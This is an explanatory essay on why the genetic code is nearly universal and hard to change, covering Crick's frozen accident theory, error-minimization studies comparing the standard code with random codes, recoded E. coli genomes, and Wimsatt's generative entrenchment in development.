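To make a protein, a cell copies a gene from DNA into RNA and reads the copy three letters at a time. RNA has four letters, U, C, A and G, so there are 4³ = 64 possible groups of three, called codons. Of these, 61 stand for amino acids and three mark the end of the protein. Since there are only twenty amino acids, most have several codons. Serine has six, while methionine and tryptophan have one each.

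Small molecules called transfer RNAs (tRNAs) connect codons to amino acids. An enzyme attaches an amino acid to one end of the tRNA, and three letters at the other end, the anticodon, pair with the codon. A codon's meaning therefore depends on which amino acid the enzyme attaches to the tRNA that pairs with it. With 64 codons and 21 possible meanings (twenty amino acids and "stop"), there are more than 10⁸⁴ conceivable codes, yet nearly all organisms use the same one.

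The assignments in this standard code follow a pattern. Crick (1968), in *The Origin of the Genetic Code*, noted that codons differing only in their last letter often have the same meaning, and that every codon with U in the middle stands for a water-repelling amino acid. Any theory of the code's origin must explain both this pattern and the code's near-universality.

### Crick's argument

Crick set out two extreme explanations for why all organisms share a code. On the stereochemical theory, each amino acid has a chemical affinity for its codons, so the code could not have been otherwise. The frozen accident theory has four steps:

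1. The early assignments of codons to amino acids were at least partly arbitrary.
2. Cells came to have many highly evolved proteins, so changing the meaning of one codon would now alter a large number of them at once.
3. So many simultaneous changes would be lethal, or at least very harmful, unless many other mutations corrected them at the same time.
4. Lineages with a changed code therefore die out, and the code stays as it is.

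This explains why the code doesn't change. To explain why it is the same everywhere, Crick had to add that all life descends from one organism or one closely interbreeding population.

A rough calculation shows how strongly the harm from reassigning a codon depends on how often the genome uses it. *E. coli* uses the serine codons UCG and UCA in about 18,000 places. Suppose that those codons suddenly stood for another amino acid, that each replacement lowered fitness by 0.01 percent, and that the effects multiplied. Fitness would fall to 0.9999¹⁸⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.17, of its original value. If each replacement lowered fitness by 0.1 percent, fitness would be practically zero. But if a genome used a codon in only ten places, replacements that each lowered fitness by 0.1 percent would lower it by only about 1 percent in total.

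Crick supposed that the genetic code of early cells covered only a few amino acids but used nearly all the codons. A new amino acid could take over some of an old one's codons if the benefit in at least one protein outweighed the damage to the rest. The damage would be smallest if the two amino acids were similar, so similar amino acids would tend to end up with similar codons. As proteins became more numerous and more refined, such takeovers did more damage, until none was worthwhile. This process could produce an orderly code even though cells reached it "by a rather random path".

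Some features of the code would have frozen earlier than others. Crick thought cells must have read three letters at a time almost from the beginning, because a switch from two to three would have garbled every existing gene. The meanings of individual codons could have kept changing for longer.

Crick called his own theory "too accommodating" because it could loosely explain almost any code. He thought it essential to pursue the stereochemical theory, since experiments could at least show whether the affinities existed.

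### Accident and freezing are separate claims

"Accident" means that a different code could easily have become established, and "frozen" means that the code then became fixed. If chemistry had determined every assignment, the code would not be an accident, but cells full of evolved proteins might still be unable to change it. An arbitrary code could also remain easy to change. Crick thought the very first code was like this, and that later takeovers may have erased all trace of it.

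The universality of the code doesn't settle either claim, because organisms would share a code if chemistry permitted only one, or if they had all inherited one they could no longer change. They might also share one because cells with the same code can use each other's genes.

### Was the code an accident?

The microbiologist Carl Woese was the main early supporter of the stereochemical theory. The biochemist Michael Yarus and his colleagues later found better evidence for it by searching for short RNA molecules that bind particular amino acids. For some amino acids, the RNAs that bound them contained the matching codons or anticodons more often than expected by chance. Yarus's group concluded that most of today's amino acids entered the code during an early period when RNA bound them directly.

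Koonin (2017), in *Frozen Accident Pushing 50*, reviewed this evidence and did not find it compelling. It was statistically significant for only five amino acids, and the matching triplet was sometimes the codon and sometimes the anticodon. These amino acids are also complex and probably did not exist when the code began. The last objection is weaker against the more modest claim that affinity helped assign codons to a few amino acids added later.

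To test whether affinity for the anticodon still matters, Crick suggested altering a tRNA's anticodon and seeing whether the tRNA still accepts the same amino acid. One altered tyrosine tRNA already seemed to do so in 1968. Miyachi and Ichihashi (2026), in *Experimental verification of the error minimization theory using non-standard genetic codes*, made much larger changes in a cell-free mixture that produces proteins. They began with a minimal code of 21 tRNAs, which left many codons unused, and added tRNAs for alanine, serine or leucine with altered anticodons. The enzymes that attach these three amino acids to tRNAs do not recognize the anticodon. In 25 trials, each assigning one unused codon to one of these amino acids, the mixture generally made a working protein, although serine failed at the codon GGG. Modern translation therefore does not require a chemical match between codon and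 amino acid, but the experiment can't rule out that one existed four billion years ago.

The biochemist J. T. Wong proposed that the code grew alongside the pathways cells use to make amino acids. The earliest proteins would have used only simple amino acids available in the environment. When cells evolved a way to convert one amino acid into another, the product took over some of its precursor's codons. For example, cells make glutamine from glutamate, and the codons of the two differ only in their first letter (CAA and CAG for glutamine, GAA and GAG for glutamate).

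Part of Wong's theory is hard to dispute, because cells could not use an amino acid before it was available. Koonin counts ten amino acids as early, since they turn up both in meteorites and in experiments that imitate the chemistry of the young Earth. But the theory also predicts which blocks of codons were divided and how, and Koonin thinks these predictions hold up less well. Even if they were right, the theory would not make the code inevitable, because the final assignments would still depend on which pathways evolved first and which codons the precursors happened to have.

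Crick was troubled by the question of why only one code survived, and remarked that it was easy, but "rather glib", to say that several codes arose and the best one won. In 2006, Vetsigian, Woese and Goldenfeld proposed that the reason was horizontal gene transfer, in which cells acquire genes from neighbours rather than from parents. A gene is useful to its new owner only if the owner reads it in roughly the same way, so cells with a widely shared code have access to more innovations. In their simulations, as Koonin describes them, random initial codes became more diverse without gene transfer, while all but a few disappeared with it. Later models with finite populations ended with a single code over a range of transfer rates.

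The advantage of sharing a code explains why lineages ended up with the same one, but not which one, just as the advantage of driving on the same side as everyone else doesn't determine whether that side is left or right. In the later models, the winning code resembled the real one in structure, so the general pattern may be more repeatable than the individual assignments. Gene transfer also means that the code could have become universal without every other lineage dying out.

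The main evidence against pure chance is that the code's pattern limits the damage done by errors. Wolf and Koonin (2007) wrote in *On the origin of the translation system and the genetic code* that this seemed to falsify the frozen accident "in its pure form". Ten years later, Koonin defended a mixed account. The enzymes that attach amino acids to tRNAs belong to protein families that had already diversified before those enzymes evolved. Cells must therefore have been making fairly accurate proteins without them, which suggests that RNA once matched amino acids to tRNAs.

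In Koonin's scenario, each ancestor of today's tRNAs held its amino acid in a pocket well away from the anticodon. Chemistry determined which RNA carried which amino acid, but the anticodon was arbitrary. When cells duplicated one of these RNAs, the copy had a similar pocket and so bound a similar amino acid. If the copy's anticodon had changed by only one letter, similar amino acids would end up with neighbouring codons without any selection for that arrangement. Crick had earlier noted that separate sites for the amino acid and the anticodon would allow chance to play a part.

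*Avoiding Catastrophic Mutations Accurately Predicts Amino Acid to Codon Pairing* (2025) presents a model in which amino acids joined the code where they would cause the fewest disastrous mutations. The model accounts for most of the codon table, but histidine, glutamate, lysine and serine have codons that were worse than others available when they joined, and the paper treats these four as frozen accidents. Chance in the first few assignments could also have affected the whole table. If the first amino acids had been assigned different codons, the same rule might have produced an inverted version of today's code.

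None of these theories predicts the full codon table. That failure isn't positive evidence of chance, since a cause may have left no trace. Koonin treats the frozen accident as a null hypothesis that stands until someone finds a specific process to replace it. Biologists also have no independently evolved code for comparison, because all the known variant codes are modifications of the standard one.

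### How a code can change without killing the cell

Koonin cites a survey of 23 variant codes. They include eight cases in which a stop codon gained or changed its meaning, eight in which a codon fell out of use, and ten in which a codon switched from one amino acid to another. Each variant involves only one or two reassignments, usually of rare amino acids. Most come from bacteria with very small genomes or from mitochondria and other cell compartments with a little DNA of their own.

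Variants of the genetic code are also uncommon. More than 99 percent of known bacterial and archaeal species use the standard bacterial code, according to *gTranslate*, a 2026 paper on software for detecting the exceptions. In *A computational screen for alternative genetic codes in over 250,000 genomes*, Shulgina and Eddy (2021) found only five new reassignments, all of arginine codons.

Biologists have two main explanations for how reassignment can happen. In the first, called codon capture, the codon disappears from the genome before its meaning changes. *Comparative Plastid Genomics of Green-Colored Dinoflagellates Unveils Parallel Genome Compaction* uses codon capture to explain how AUA could have changed from isoleucine to methionine in the plastids (the compartments where photosynthesis takes place) of certain algae. In this account, mutations first turned every AUA into AUU or AUC,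 which also stand for isoleucine. The tRNA that read AUA then had no function, so its loss did no harm. Next, a methionine tRNA evolved that could read AUA, which had no effect because the codon was absent. Finally, new mutations brought AUA back as a codon for methionine. Selection could act on each of these last mutations separately, so the cell never had to survive thousands of changes at once.

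Codon capture is more likely in a small genome. The mitochondria of some yeasts have only seven or eight protein-coding genes. *Natural reassignment of CUU and CUA sense codons to alanine* describes one such yeast, *Ashbya*, in which codons that normally stand for leucine now stand for alanine. The mitochondria of a related yeast don't use this group of codons at all, as expected at an intermediate stage of codon capture.

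In the second explanation, the ambiguous intermediate, two tRNAs compete for the codon, and the cell reads it both ways for a time. *Complex phylogenetic distribution of a non-canonical genetic code in green algae* notes that the two mechanisms can work together. *Crick Wobble and Superwobble in Standard Genetic Code Evolution* reports that the yeast *Candida* reads the leucine codon CUG mostly as serine, but the tRNA responsible still carries leucine a small part of the time, which shows that cells can tolerate at least some ambiguity. Crick's account of the early code relied on ambiguous codons, but he thought that later cells could no longer tolerate such changes.

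Stop codons change meaning disproportionately often, probably because each gene needs only one. The most common reassignment turns the stop codon UGA into a codon for tryptophan, and it has happened independently in several lineages. Small genomes often mutate towards the letters A and T (U in RNA). A change from UGA to UAA replaces a G with an A and leaves the stop signal intact, so this mutational pressure can remove UGA from a genome. The same pressure can then turn UGG, the usual tryptophan codon, into UGA. Koonin knows of no evidence that any modern changes to the code were adaptive, and attributes them to such mutational pressure and to drift.

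A few changes have been more extensive. *Comparative genomic analysis of trypanosomatid protists illuminates an extensive change* (2025) describes how single-celled parasites of the genus *Blastocrithidia* have reassigned all their stop codons. The species share exactly the same altered code, so it probably changed in their common ancestor and has been frozen since.

### Genomes rebuilt with fewer codons

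Engineers can deliberately carry out the first step of codon capture in genomes far larger than those of mitochondria. In *Total synthesis of Escherichia coli with a recoded genome* (2019), Fredens, Wang and colleagues built an *E. coli* strain that does not use two serine codons, UCG and UCA, or the stop codon UAG. They synthesised the entire genome of four million letters and replaced 18,214 codons with synonymous ones. The new strain, Syn61, took 1.6 times as long to double as its parent in a rich medium.

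Every replacement codon in Syn61 was a synonym, so its proteins have the same amino acid sequences as before. Its slower growth therefore doesn't measure how harmful a different code would be. Some of the slowdown may come from disrupting other functions of the DNA sequence. The original recoding plan failed at seven codons, six of which lay in stretches of DNA that also help to control a neighbouring essential gene. Fredens and colleagues had to find other ways to change or bypass all seven.

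The strain also allowed a direct test of Crick's claim that changing a codon's meaning is harmful because so many proteins contain it. The team gave Syn61 and its parent the machinery to read UCG as an artificial amino acid. This was extremely toxic to the parent, which still had UCG throughout its genes, but harmless to Syn61, which had none. They could also delete from Syn61 the only tRNA that reads UCA, a tRNA *E. coli* normally cannot live without. When the same laboratory later removed everything that reads the three missing codons, growth slowed further, but repeated mutation and selection restored most of the lost speed.

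In 2025 the laboratory produced Syn57, a strain with seven fewer codons than normal. It lacks four of the six serine codons, two of the four alanine codons and one stop codon. MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *Syn57 represents a new chapter in the genetic code of life* reports over 101,000 codon replacements. Some regions were hard to recode or stunted growth when recoded, so the team chose different synonymous codons or separated overlapping genes. A competing group's 57-codon design, assembled in seven sections, called for 62,007 synonymous replacements. Its paper, *Synthetic genomes unveil the effects of synonymous recoding* (2024), describes such replacements as frequently lethal, even though they leave the proteins' sequences unchanged.

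Removing stop codons from a genome requires far fewer edits than removing sense codons. An earlier *E. coli* strain had lost all 321 of its UAG codons. Grome and colleagues then removed UGA as well, leaving UAA as the only stop codon. *Genomically recoded organisms* (2025) describes the result as a 62-codon genome.

These strains do not show that natural evolution could easily do the same. The engineers planned thousands of edits for a benefit that would come only at the end, but selection cannot favor a mutation for its future benefit. Drift and mutational bias can remove a codon from a few genes, but are very unlikely to remove one from 18,000 places.

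A changed code can also isolate a lineage genetically. The US Department of Energy's Genomic Science Program reports that recoding can protect bacteria from viruses and block horizontal gene transfer. Resistance to viruses is an advantage, but a lineage that can't use its neighbours' genes loses a major source of new abilities. Koonin thinks this loss and the damage to existing proteins have kept the code nearly universal.

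Cells rarely add a twenty-first amino acid, even though an addition needn't change the meaning of any codon in use. In *What Froze the Genetic Code?*, Ribas de Pouplana, Torres and Rafels-Ybern (2017) suggest that the limits of the translation machinery are the reason. Every tRNA needs features that its own enzyme recognises and the other enzymes don't, and with twenty amino acids there may be little room for another distinct set. Some organisms have nevertheless added selenocysteine or pyrrolysine, each by using a stop codon.

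### Which form of the argument survives

Crick's reasoning holds for codons that a genome uses in many important places, as the toxicity test in Syn61's parent confirms, but his statement that any change would be lethal or nearly so is too strong. The code is frozen in the sense that nearly every route to a very different code passes through cells that could not compete. That obstacle is smaller when a codon has become rare, which is when most natural reassignments have occurred.

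A weaker form of the accident claim can still be defended, though with less support. The pattern in the codon table makes it very unlikely that chance alone decided every assignment. But the processes that best explain the pattern, such as amino acids taking over codons from similar ones, could have produced many different orderly codes. Which one became universal probably depended on early events that could have gone differently.

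The code's survival for over three billion years is therefore poor evidence that it is better than the alternatives. Koonin argues that different codes may not differ much in fitness, since bacteria with artificially altered codes can survive, though nobody has thoroughly studied their fitness. If so, the standard code has lasted mainly because the intermediate steps in changing it are so harmful, and researchers have to judge its quality by comparing it with other possible codes.

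## Whether the genetic code is better than chance

Cells sometimes misread a codon, and mutations sometimes turn one codon into another. The harm depends partly on which amino acid the protein gets instead. If one water-repelling amino acid replaces another inside a protein, the protein will often still fold, but a water-attracting one could ruin it. These errors therefore do less damage if codons that differ by one letter stand for similar amino acids. Biologists call this property of a code error minimization. To test whether the standard code has more of it than chance would produce, they compare it with large numbers of imaginary codes.

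### The cost of an error

The comparison needs a number for each amino acid's chemical character. Most studies use polar requirement, which Woese and his colleagues measured in the 1960s from how far amino acids travel in mixtures of water and an organic solvent. It runs from 4.8 for cysteine, which repels water, to 13.0 for aspartate, which strongly attracts it. The cost of a code is then

cost = Σ w(c, c′) [h(c) − h(c′)]² ÷ Σ w(c, c′).

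The sums cover every pair of codons c and c′ that differ in one letter, except pairs that include a stop codon. h(c) is the polar requirement of the amino acid that c encodes, and w weights each error by how likely it is.

Take UUU, which stands for phenylalanine (5.0). It has nine neighbours:

| Letter changed | New codon and amino acid | Squared differences |
|---|---|---|
| First | CUU leucine (4.9), AUU isoleucine (4.9), GUU valine (5.6) | 0.01, 0.01, 0.36 |
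| Second | UCU serine (7.5), UAU tyrosine (5.4), UGU cysteine (4.8) | 6.25, 0.16, 0.04 |
| Third | UUC phenylalanine (5.0), UUA and UUG leucine (4.9) | 0, 0.01, 0.01 |

With equal weights the average is 6.85/9, or 0.76, and nearly all of it comes from serine. For GAU, an aspartate codon, the average is 22.8, because aspartate is so extreme that it differs greatly from most of its neighbours. But its position could be much worse, since exchanging codons between phenylalanine and aspartate would raise the average for UUU and GAU together from 11.8 to 35.2.

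### One in a million

Haig and Hurst (1991), in *A Quantitative Measure of Error Minimization in the Genetic Code*, compared the standard code with 10,000 random ones. They kept the stop codons and the 20 groups of synonymous codons fixed and shuffled only the amino acids assigned to the groups, which allows 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, codes. With all single-base changes weighted equally, the standard code had an error score of 5.19, and the random codes averaged 9.41. Only two of the 10,000 scored lower than the standard code.

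Freeland and Hurst (1998), in *The Genetic Code Is One in a Million*, repeated this with a million random codes and found 114 that were better than the standard code. They then changed the weights to reflect how common different errors are. Cells misread the third letter of a codon most often and the second least often, and they confuse U with C, or A with G, more easily than other pairs. Freeland and Hurst gave every third-letter error a weight of 1. For the first letter, they used 1 for the easily confused pairs and 0.5 for other substitutions, and for the second letter 0.5 and 0.1. With these weights, the standard code's error score was 2.63, against an average of 7.63, and only one of the million random codes scored lower, at 2.61.

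One success in a million trials is consistent with a true frequency of about five in a million, so the one-in-a-million figure is only a rough estimate. Still, the result rules out the idea that chance alone matched the amino acids to these groups of codons.

### What the figure depends on

The weights raised the code's rank about a hundredfold, but the evidence for them is thin. In a review published with Novozhilov, Wolf and Koonin's *Evolution of the genetic code* (2007), the biologist David Ardell pointed out that much of the evidence comes from experiments on a single codon, UUU, and that two of the sources disagree about errors in the first letter. Haig and Hurst had also warned that modern error rates may partly be a result of the code. The code makes errors in the second letter especially harmful, so cells could have evolved to read that letter more accurately. Freeland and Hurst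 thought it more likely that the biases result from simple chemistry and existed before the code.

The choice of chemical property matters even more. When scored by hydropathy, another measure of water-repellence, 89 of Haig and Hurst's 10,000 codes were better than the standard one. About 30 percent were better when scored by the amino acids' volume, and 93 percent when scored by isoelectric point, which reflects electric charge. Freeland and Hurst used polar requirement because it had given the strongest result of the four properties. Choosing the best of four tests exaggerates the significance about fourfold, which is far too little to account for the result. *Extreme genetic code optimality from a molecular dynamics calculation* (Butler and Goldenfeld, 2007) derived polar requirement from simulated molecules instead of experiments, and the standard code then compared better with random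 codes than it had on any earlier measure.

But a protein depends on more than one property of its amino acids. Rozhoňová, Martí-Gómez and colleagues (2024), in *Robust genetic codes enhance protein evolvability*, grouped amino acids by seven properties and calculated the share of single-letter mutations that leave the group unchanged. The share was 38.5 percent for the standard code, and it was at least as high for 5.48 percent of 100,000 shuffled codes. Some other studies score the similarity of amino acids by how often they replace one another in real proteins, but this is circular. Replacements that need only one changed letter occur more often, so such scores already reflect the standard code.

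The rank also depends on which codes researchers compare it with. Shuffling amino acids among fixed groups of codons preserves the standard code's redundancy, including all its harmless third-letter changes. In *The genetic code at the balance point of error and demand*, Seo, Tlusty and Jo (2026) instead scattered each amino acid's codons at random over the table. Errors then changed even isoelectric point less under natural codes than under the average random code, by 2.6 standard deviations. This result probably differs from Haig and Hurst's 93 percent mainly because scattered codes lose the protection that comes from grouping synonymous codons together.

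Other researchers have compared the standard code with a smaller set of alternatives. In a 2000 paper, Freeland, Hurst and two colleagues included only codes that fit certain assumptions about how cells came to make each amino acid. They wrote that the standard code then appears "at or very close to a global optimum for error minimization", as quoted in The Panda's Thumb's *The "best possible code"* (2008). *A Realistic Model under which the Genetic Code is Optimal* (2013) fixed seven groups of codons and restricted the other assignments on historical grounds. This left 11,520 codes, of which the standard one was the best. These results depend on whether the assumed history is correct. If evolution could have reached the excluded codes, the standard code ranked so high partly because the researchers left out competing codes.

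Random sampling almost never finds the best genetic codes in a very large set. *The optimality of the standard genetic code*, a 2018 study, used a search algorithm to look for them. Compared with the codes it found, the standard code looked much less optimized than it had in comparisons with random codes.

### Room for improvement

Shuffling allows 2.4 × 10¹⁸ codes, so even if only one in a million is better than the standard code, about 2.4 trillion are better. Novozhilov and colleagues asked how easily small changes could turn the standard code into one of these. They used Freeland and Hurst's weights and a similar set of codes, in which about four in a million were better than the standard one. Their program tested swaps of the amino acids assigned to two blocks of codons, kept the swap that improved the code most, and repeated this until no swap improved it.

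The standard code reached its lowest cost after nine exchanges. Random codes needed 19 on average, and took about eight to become as good as the standard code. Novozhilov and colleagues therefore describe the standard code as a partly optimized random code, about halfway up a local peak. It is halfway by number of exchanges, but it already has 91 percent of the cost reduction available on its path, since the early exchanges help most. Much of the remaining cost comes from arginine (polar requirement 9.1), whose codons neighbour those of cysteine (4.8) and tryptophan (5.2).

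The standard code's peak was also about average. When the program improved 300 random codes in the same way, about half ended up more robust than the standard code could become. The random codes generally reached different peaks, so selection for robustness could produce codes of similar quality with different assignments. In the LTEE, too, populations became similar in fitness but not in their exact mutations.

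Novozhilov and colleagues suggest that the code froze, as Crick argued, before it reached a fitness peak. The code could therefore be better than nearly all random codes without being the best, and selection may have improved it until it froze. But the simulation does not reconstruct that history. Ardell objected that cells which already used 20 amino acids accurately could almost never have survived the kind of exchange of codon assignments it simulates, and the researchers agreed that they had deliberately oversimplified their model.

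Seo and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion by testing a different kind of small change. They reassigned one codon at a time to a new amino acid, which produces 1,159 neighbouring codes. If the size of an error is measured by the absolute difference in polar requirement, none of these codes is better once the easily confused third-letter errors have a weight above 4.2. The weight estimated from known mutation biases is roughly 5 to 8. If the squared difference is used instead, the weight would have to exceed 214. The researchers take this as a reason to prefer absolute differences, but this is weak support because they are choosing the measure by whether it makes the code look optimal. Ardell had called this kind of reasoning fallacious in 2007. Also, even if no change to a single codon improves a code, exchanging the amino acids of two blocks might.

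A code in which every codon stood for the same amino acid would be unaffected by errors but useless. In the 2026 study, Seo and colleagues therefore also judged codes by how closely each amino acid's share of the codons matches its share of an organism's proteins. In their simulations, the standard code was near the best available compromise between limiting the effects of errors and matching these shares. However, amino acids with more codons arise more often by mutation, so the match could be partly a consequence of the code. The researchers reduced this circularity by using measured amounts of protein for many species, but acknowledge that they could not eliminate it.

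### Selection or by-product

A code can limit errors well even if selection never favoured it for doing so. Massey (2008), in *A Neutral Origin for Error Minimization in the Genetic Code*, attributes the pattern to gene duplication as the code grew, much as Koonin later did. In Massey's account, cells duplicated the genes for both a tRNA and the enzyme that attaches its amino acid. The new enzyme tended to bind a similar amino acid, and the new tRNA tended to read a neighbouring codon. In *E. coli*, for example, 12 of 13 mutant tRNAs that read a stop codon had gained that ability through a single change in the anticodon.

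Massey simulated this growth and scored the results with an index that combines amino acids' composition, polarity and volume. Only 0.03 percent of ordinary shuffled codes were as good as the standard one. When the program placed similar amino acids one after another on neighbouring codons, the share rose to between 0.1 and 0.8 percent. In the most successful model, the code began with valine, alanine, aspartate and glycine, one for each middle letter of a codon, and was later divided by the first letter and then the third. Up to 22 percent of these codes were at least as good as the standard one, but the share was 0.3 percent under the loosest rule for which amino acids counted as similar.

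Massey (2015), in *Genetic Code Evolution Reveals the Neutral Emergence of Mutational Robustness*, also argues that direct selection would have had great difficulty producing the code's robustness, because a small reduction in the harm from later errors was unlikely to outweigh the disruption caused by each codon reassignment. Massey uses the term "pseudaptations" for useful traits that were not selected for their usefulness.

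Defenders of selection reply that the simulations require new amino acids to resemble old ones, so similar amino acids should be expected to end up together. Duplication makes this rule plausible, but nobody knows how strict it was, and the result depends heavily on that. They also note that the most successful model takes its first four amino acids and their middle letters from the real code. A result of 22 percent means that the standard code's robustness is not surprising under this model, but it does not show that selection was absent.

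Selection could also have acted while the code was growing, without rearranging a finished one. If lineages added the same amino acid at different codons, the lineages whose misread proteins worked better would have tended to survive. Selection might even explain Massey's rule if, as Crick supposed, a new amino acid did least damage when it resembled the one it replaced. Selection would then have acted against disruption, and robustness to later errors would be a by-product, so the two accounts are more similar than they first appear. Novozhilov and Koonin (2009), in *Exceptional error minimization in putative primordial genetic codes*, report that likely early codes with only ten amino acids were already exceptionally robust, which fits either account.

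Error rates in early cells could help distinguish between the explanations, but biologists have no direct measurements of them. According to *A four-column theory for the origin of the genetic code*, if selection reshuffled the assignments to reduce errors, the middle letter determines so much of an amino acid's character because cells rarely misread it. If error rates were equal at all three positions, a code that swapped the roles of the first and middle letters would have worked equally well. If the pattern instead comes from the order in which amino acids joined the code, error rates should have almost no effect on it.

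### Robust codes and the evolution of proteins

A code that softens the effects of mutations also makes large improvements rarer, so it isn't obvious whether it helps or hinders later evolution. Rozhoňová and colleagues tested this using data from earlier experiments, which had measured how well four proteins worked with nearly every combination of amino acids at three or four positions. They used a computer to translate every possible gene sequence for those positions under the standard code and 100,000 shuffled codes, and then to count the local fitness peaks, where an evolving population can get stuck.

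More robust codes tended to produce fewer peaks, though the relationship was often weak. For GB1, a bacterial protein that binds antibodies, the standard code produced 115 peaks. The median for the shuffled codes was 231, and only 0.037 percent of them had as few as the standard code. For a bacterial antitoxin tested against one of two toxins, 57 percent of the shuffled codes had as few peaks as the standard code. *Genetic code robustness and protein evolvability are correlated and protein-specific* (Metzger, 2024) describes the link as real but dependent on the protein. In five of the six data sets, simulated populations reached higher fitness under the standard code than under 85 percent of the shuffled ones. Because selection cannot favor a code for its future benefits, this benefit is probably a by-product of robustness, however the robustness arose.

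## Generative entrenchment: why early-built parts resist change

The genetic code is hard to change because every protein in a cell depends on it. The code is an extreme case, but some parts of an animal also have many others depending on them, because an embryo builds its body in stages that each start from what the last one produced. The philosopher of biology William Wimsatt calls this kind of dependence generative entrenchment, and he uses it to explain why some features of organisms have hardly changed over hundreds of millions of years.

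### What the term means

Wimsatt and Schank (2004), in *Generative Entrenchment, Modularity and Evolvability*, picture a developing organism as a network of nodes and arrows. Each node is a part, process or event, and an arrow runs from it to every other node it directly affects. A node's generative entrenchment is how much of the organism lies downstream of it. Wimsatt and Schank deliberately leave open how to measure this in practice, but the simplest way is to count the downstream nodes. If A affects B and C, and C affects D, then A has three nodes downstream, C has one, and B and D have none.

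A part is entrenched when the development of other parts depends on it, which is different from being important to the adult. An adult dragonfly cannot hunt without its wings, but few other parts of its body need the wings in order to form. The notochord, a stiff rod in vertebrate embryos, leaves only remnants in an adult mammal's spine, yet the spinal cord and vertebrae need signals from it to develop properly.

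Entrenchment is also different from age. Old features tend to have more dependents because evolution has had longer to build on them, but a pseudogene (a broken copy of a gene) can be very old without anything depending on it. An entrenched part doesn't have to be better than the alternatives. In *Entrenchment as a Theoretical Tool in Evolutionary Developmental Biology*, Wimsatt (2015) gives the example of inch and metric screw threads, which both persist because so much machinery uses each.

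### Riedl's burden

The Viennese zoologist Rupert Riedl published much the same idea in 1975 under the name "burden". His evidence came mainly from anatomy. As Wimsatt recounts in *Echoes of Haeckel?*, Riedl argued that the features of the mammalian limb became fixed from the centre outwards, as newer features came to depend on older ones. By the time of the first mammals, limbs could lose fingers but no longer gain them, though each finger could still gain bones. Ichthyosaurs, reptiles that returned to the sea, evolved both extra fingers and extra finger bones, whereas whales evolved only extra finger bones.

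Riedl's theory had little influence at first, partly because he introduced it to English-speaking biologists in a 1977 paper that contained no biological examples. Wimsatt's more serious criticism is that burden predicts too little change. For instance, Riedl thought that a part carries more burden if the body contains many copies of it. But extra copies can make each one easier to change, since the others still do the job.

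### The argument and the developmental lock

A mutation that alters an early part also alters the conditions in which the parts that depend on it form, and each of them might then fail. Suppose each dependent part has a 90 percent chance of still working, independently of the rest. The chance that all of them still work is 35 percent with ten dependent parts, 0.5 percent with fifty, and 0.003 percent with a hundred. Selection will therefore remove most changes to parts that many others depend on.

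A part can become entrenched even if its original form was not a good one. If two forms would have worked equally well at the start, but later parts have adapted to one of them, switching to the other is now harmful.

Wimsatt makes the same point with his developmental lock, a model he adapted from the economist Herbert Simon. The model is a bicycle lock with ten wheels, each with ten positions. If the lock gives no clue until every wheel is right, a thief needs about five billion tries on average, half of the 10¹⁰ possible combinations. If each wheel clicks when it reaches its correct position, the thief needs about five tries per wheel, or 50 altogether.

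The wheels of the developmental lock also click, but the correct position of each one depends on the current positions of all the wheels to its left. A thief who works from left to right still needs only about 50 tries. Once the lock is open, however, moving any wheel randomly resets the correct positions of all the wheels to its right. Suppose that conditions have changed and a new position for wheel k would now be better. The chance that all the later wheels happen to be correct already is

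(1/10)^(10 − k).

| Wheel moved | Later wheels reset | Chance that all are still correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 in 10 |
| 7 | 3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 in a million |
| 1 | 9 | 1 in a billion |

A thief could move the first wheel and then solve the other nine again in about 45 tries. Evolution usually cannot do this, because organisms have to survive and reproduce at every intermediate setting.

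Wimsatt calls the model "far too simple", and its most important simplification is that every wheel depends completely on all the earlier ones. Suppose moving the first wheel resets each later wheel with a probability of only 10 percent. Each later wheel then stays correct with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91, and the chance that all nine do is 0.91⁹, or about 43 percent instead of one in a billion. The strength of entrenchment therefore depends heavily on how densely the parts are connected, and the lock model provides no estimate of this for any real organism.

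### The simulations

In 1985 the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman argued that selection could not preserve complicated gene networks against mutation. His simulated networks had 20 genes joined by 20 connections, and losing any connection reduced an organism's fitness by 0.05. After 1,000 generations in a population of 100, mutation had replaced about 45 percent of the original connections.

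Jeffrey Schank, then Wimsatt's student, ran similar simulations but made the penalty for losing a connection rise with the number of genes downstream of it. The networks lost about as many connections as Kauffman's had, but nearly all the lost connections had few genes downstream.

Later simulations used 248 connections in five classes. Losing one of the eight most valuable connections reduced fitness by 0.1, while losing one of the 128 least valuable reduced it by 0.00625. An organism whose fitness losses added up to 1 or more left no offspring. Selection preserved essentially all the connections in the top three classes and about two thirds of those in the fourth.

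The connections in the top classes became rarer at first and then recovered. Wimsatt and Schank attribute the recovery to the gradual loss of minor connections, which strengthens selection on the major ones. Losing 0.05 is a 5 percent disadvantage for an organism with a fitness of 1, but a 10 percent disadvantage once mutations have reduced its fitness to 0.5. A connection's rank therefore mattered more than its absolute value. Connections worth 0.025 settled at a frequency of 93 percent when they were in the most valuable class, but at only 25 percent when in the least valuable.

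These simulations show that fairly small differences in the harm caused by changing a part are enough for selection to keep the most entrenched parts when it can't keep everything. They don't test whether changing a part with many dependents does more harm, because Schank and Wimsatt built that assumption into them. In the larger simulations, they assigned a penalty to each connection. They also used a fixed list of correct connections in those simulations, so the results could not show whether different runs would have entrenched different networks.

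### Evidence from gene circuits and embryos

The genes that control development switch one another on and off, forming circuits. In 2006 Eric Davidson and Douglas Erwin compared the circuits that start heart development in fruit flies and vertebrates, whose last common ancestor lived more than 500 million years ago. They identified a shared core, which they called a kernel, and that ancestor presumably already had it. In 1971 Davidson and Roy Britten had suggested how such a core could become fixed. As evolution adds new layers of control that depend on the older ones, useful changes to the older layers become less likely.

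Evidence from larger numbers of genes supports the same conclusion. Wimsatt reports that in 2009 Artieri and colleagues examined 7,180 genes in several species of fruit fly and found a widespread tendency for genes with more effects to have changed less. This is only a correlation, but it doesn't depend on choosing a particularly striking organ.

The mammalian neck is a conserved feature that may not be the best possible one. Nearly all mammals except sloths and manatees have seven neck vertebrae, whereas swans can have 25. The biologist Frietson Galis found that mammals do vary in this respect. Human embryos frequently have a rib-like projection on the seventh neck vertebra, as if it belonged to the chest, but this is strongly associated with stillbirth, childhood cancers and defects in other organs. Mutations that change the neck probably disrupt many other parts of the body, so selection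 removes them even if a different number of vertebrae would do no harm by itself. Galis reasoned that birds, whose necks vary so much, must have low cancer rates, and then found that they do.

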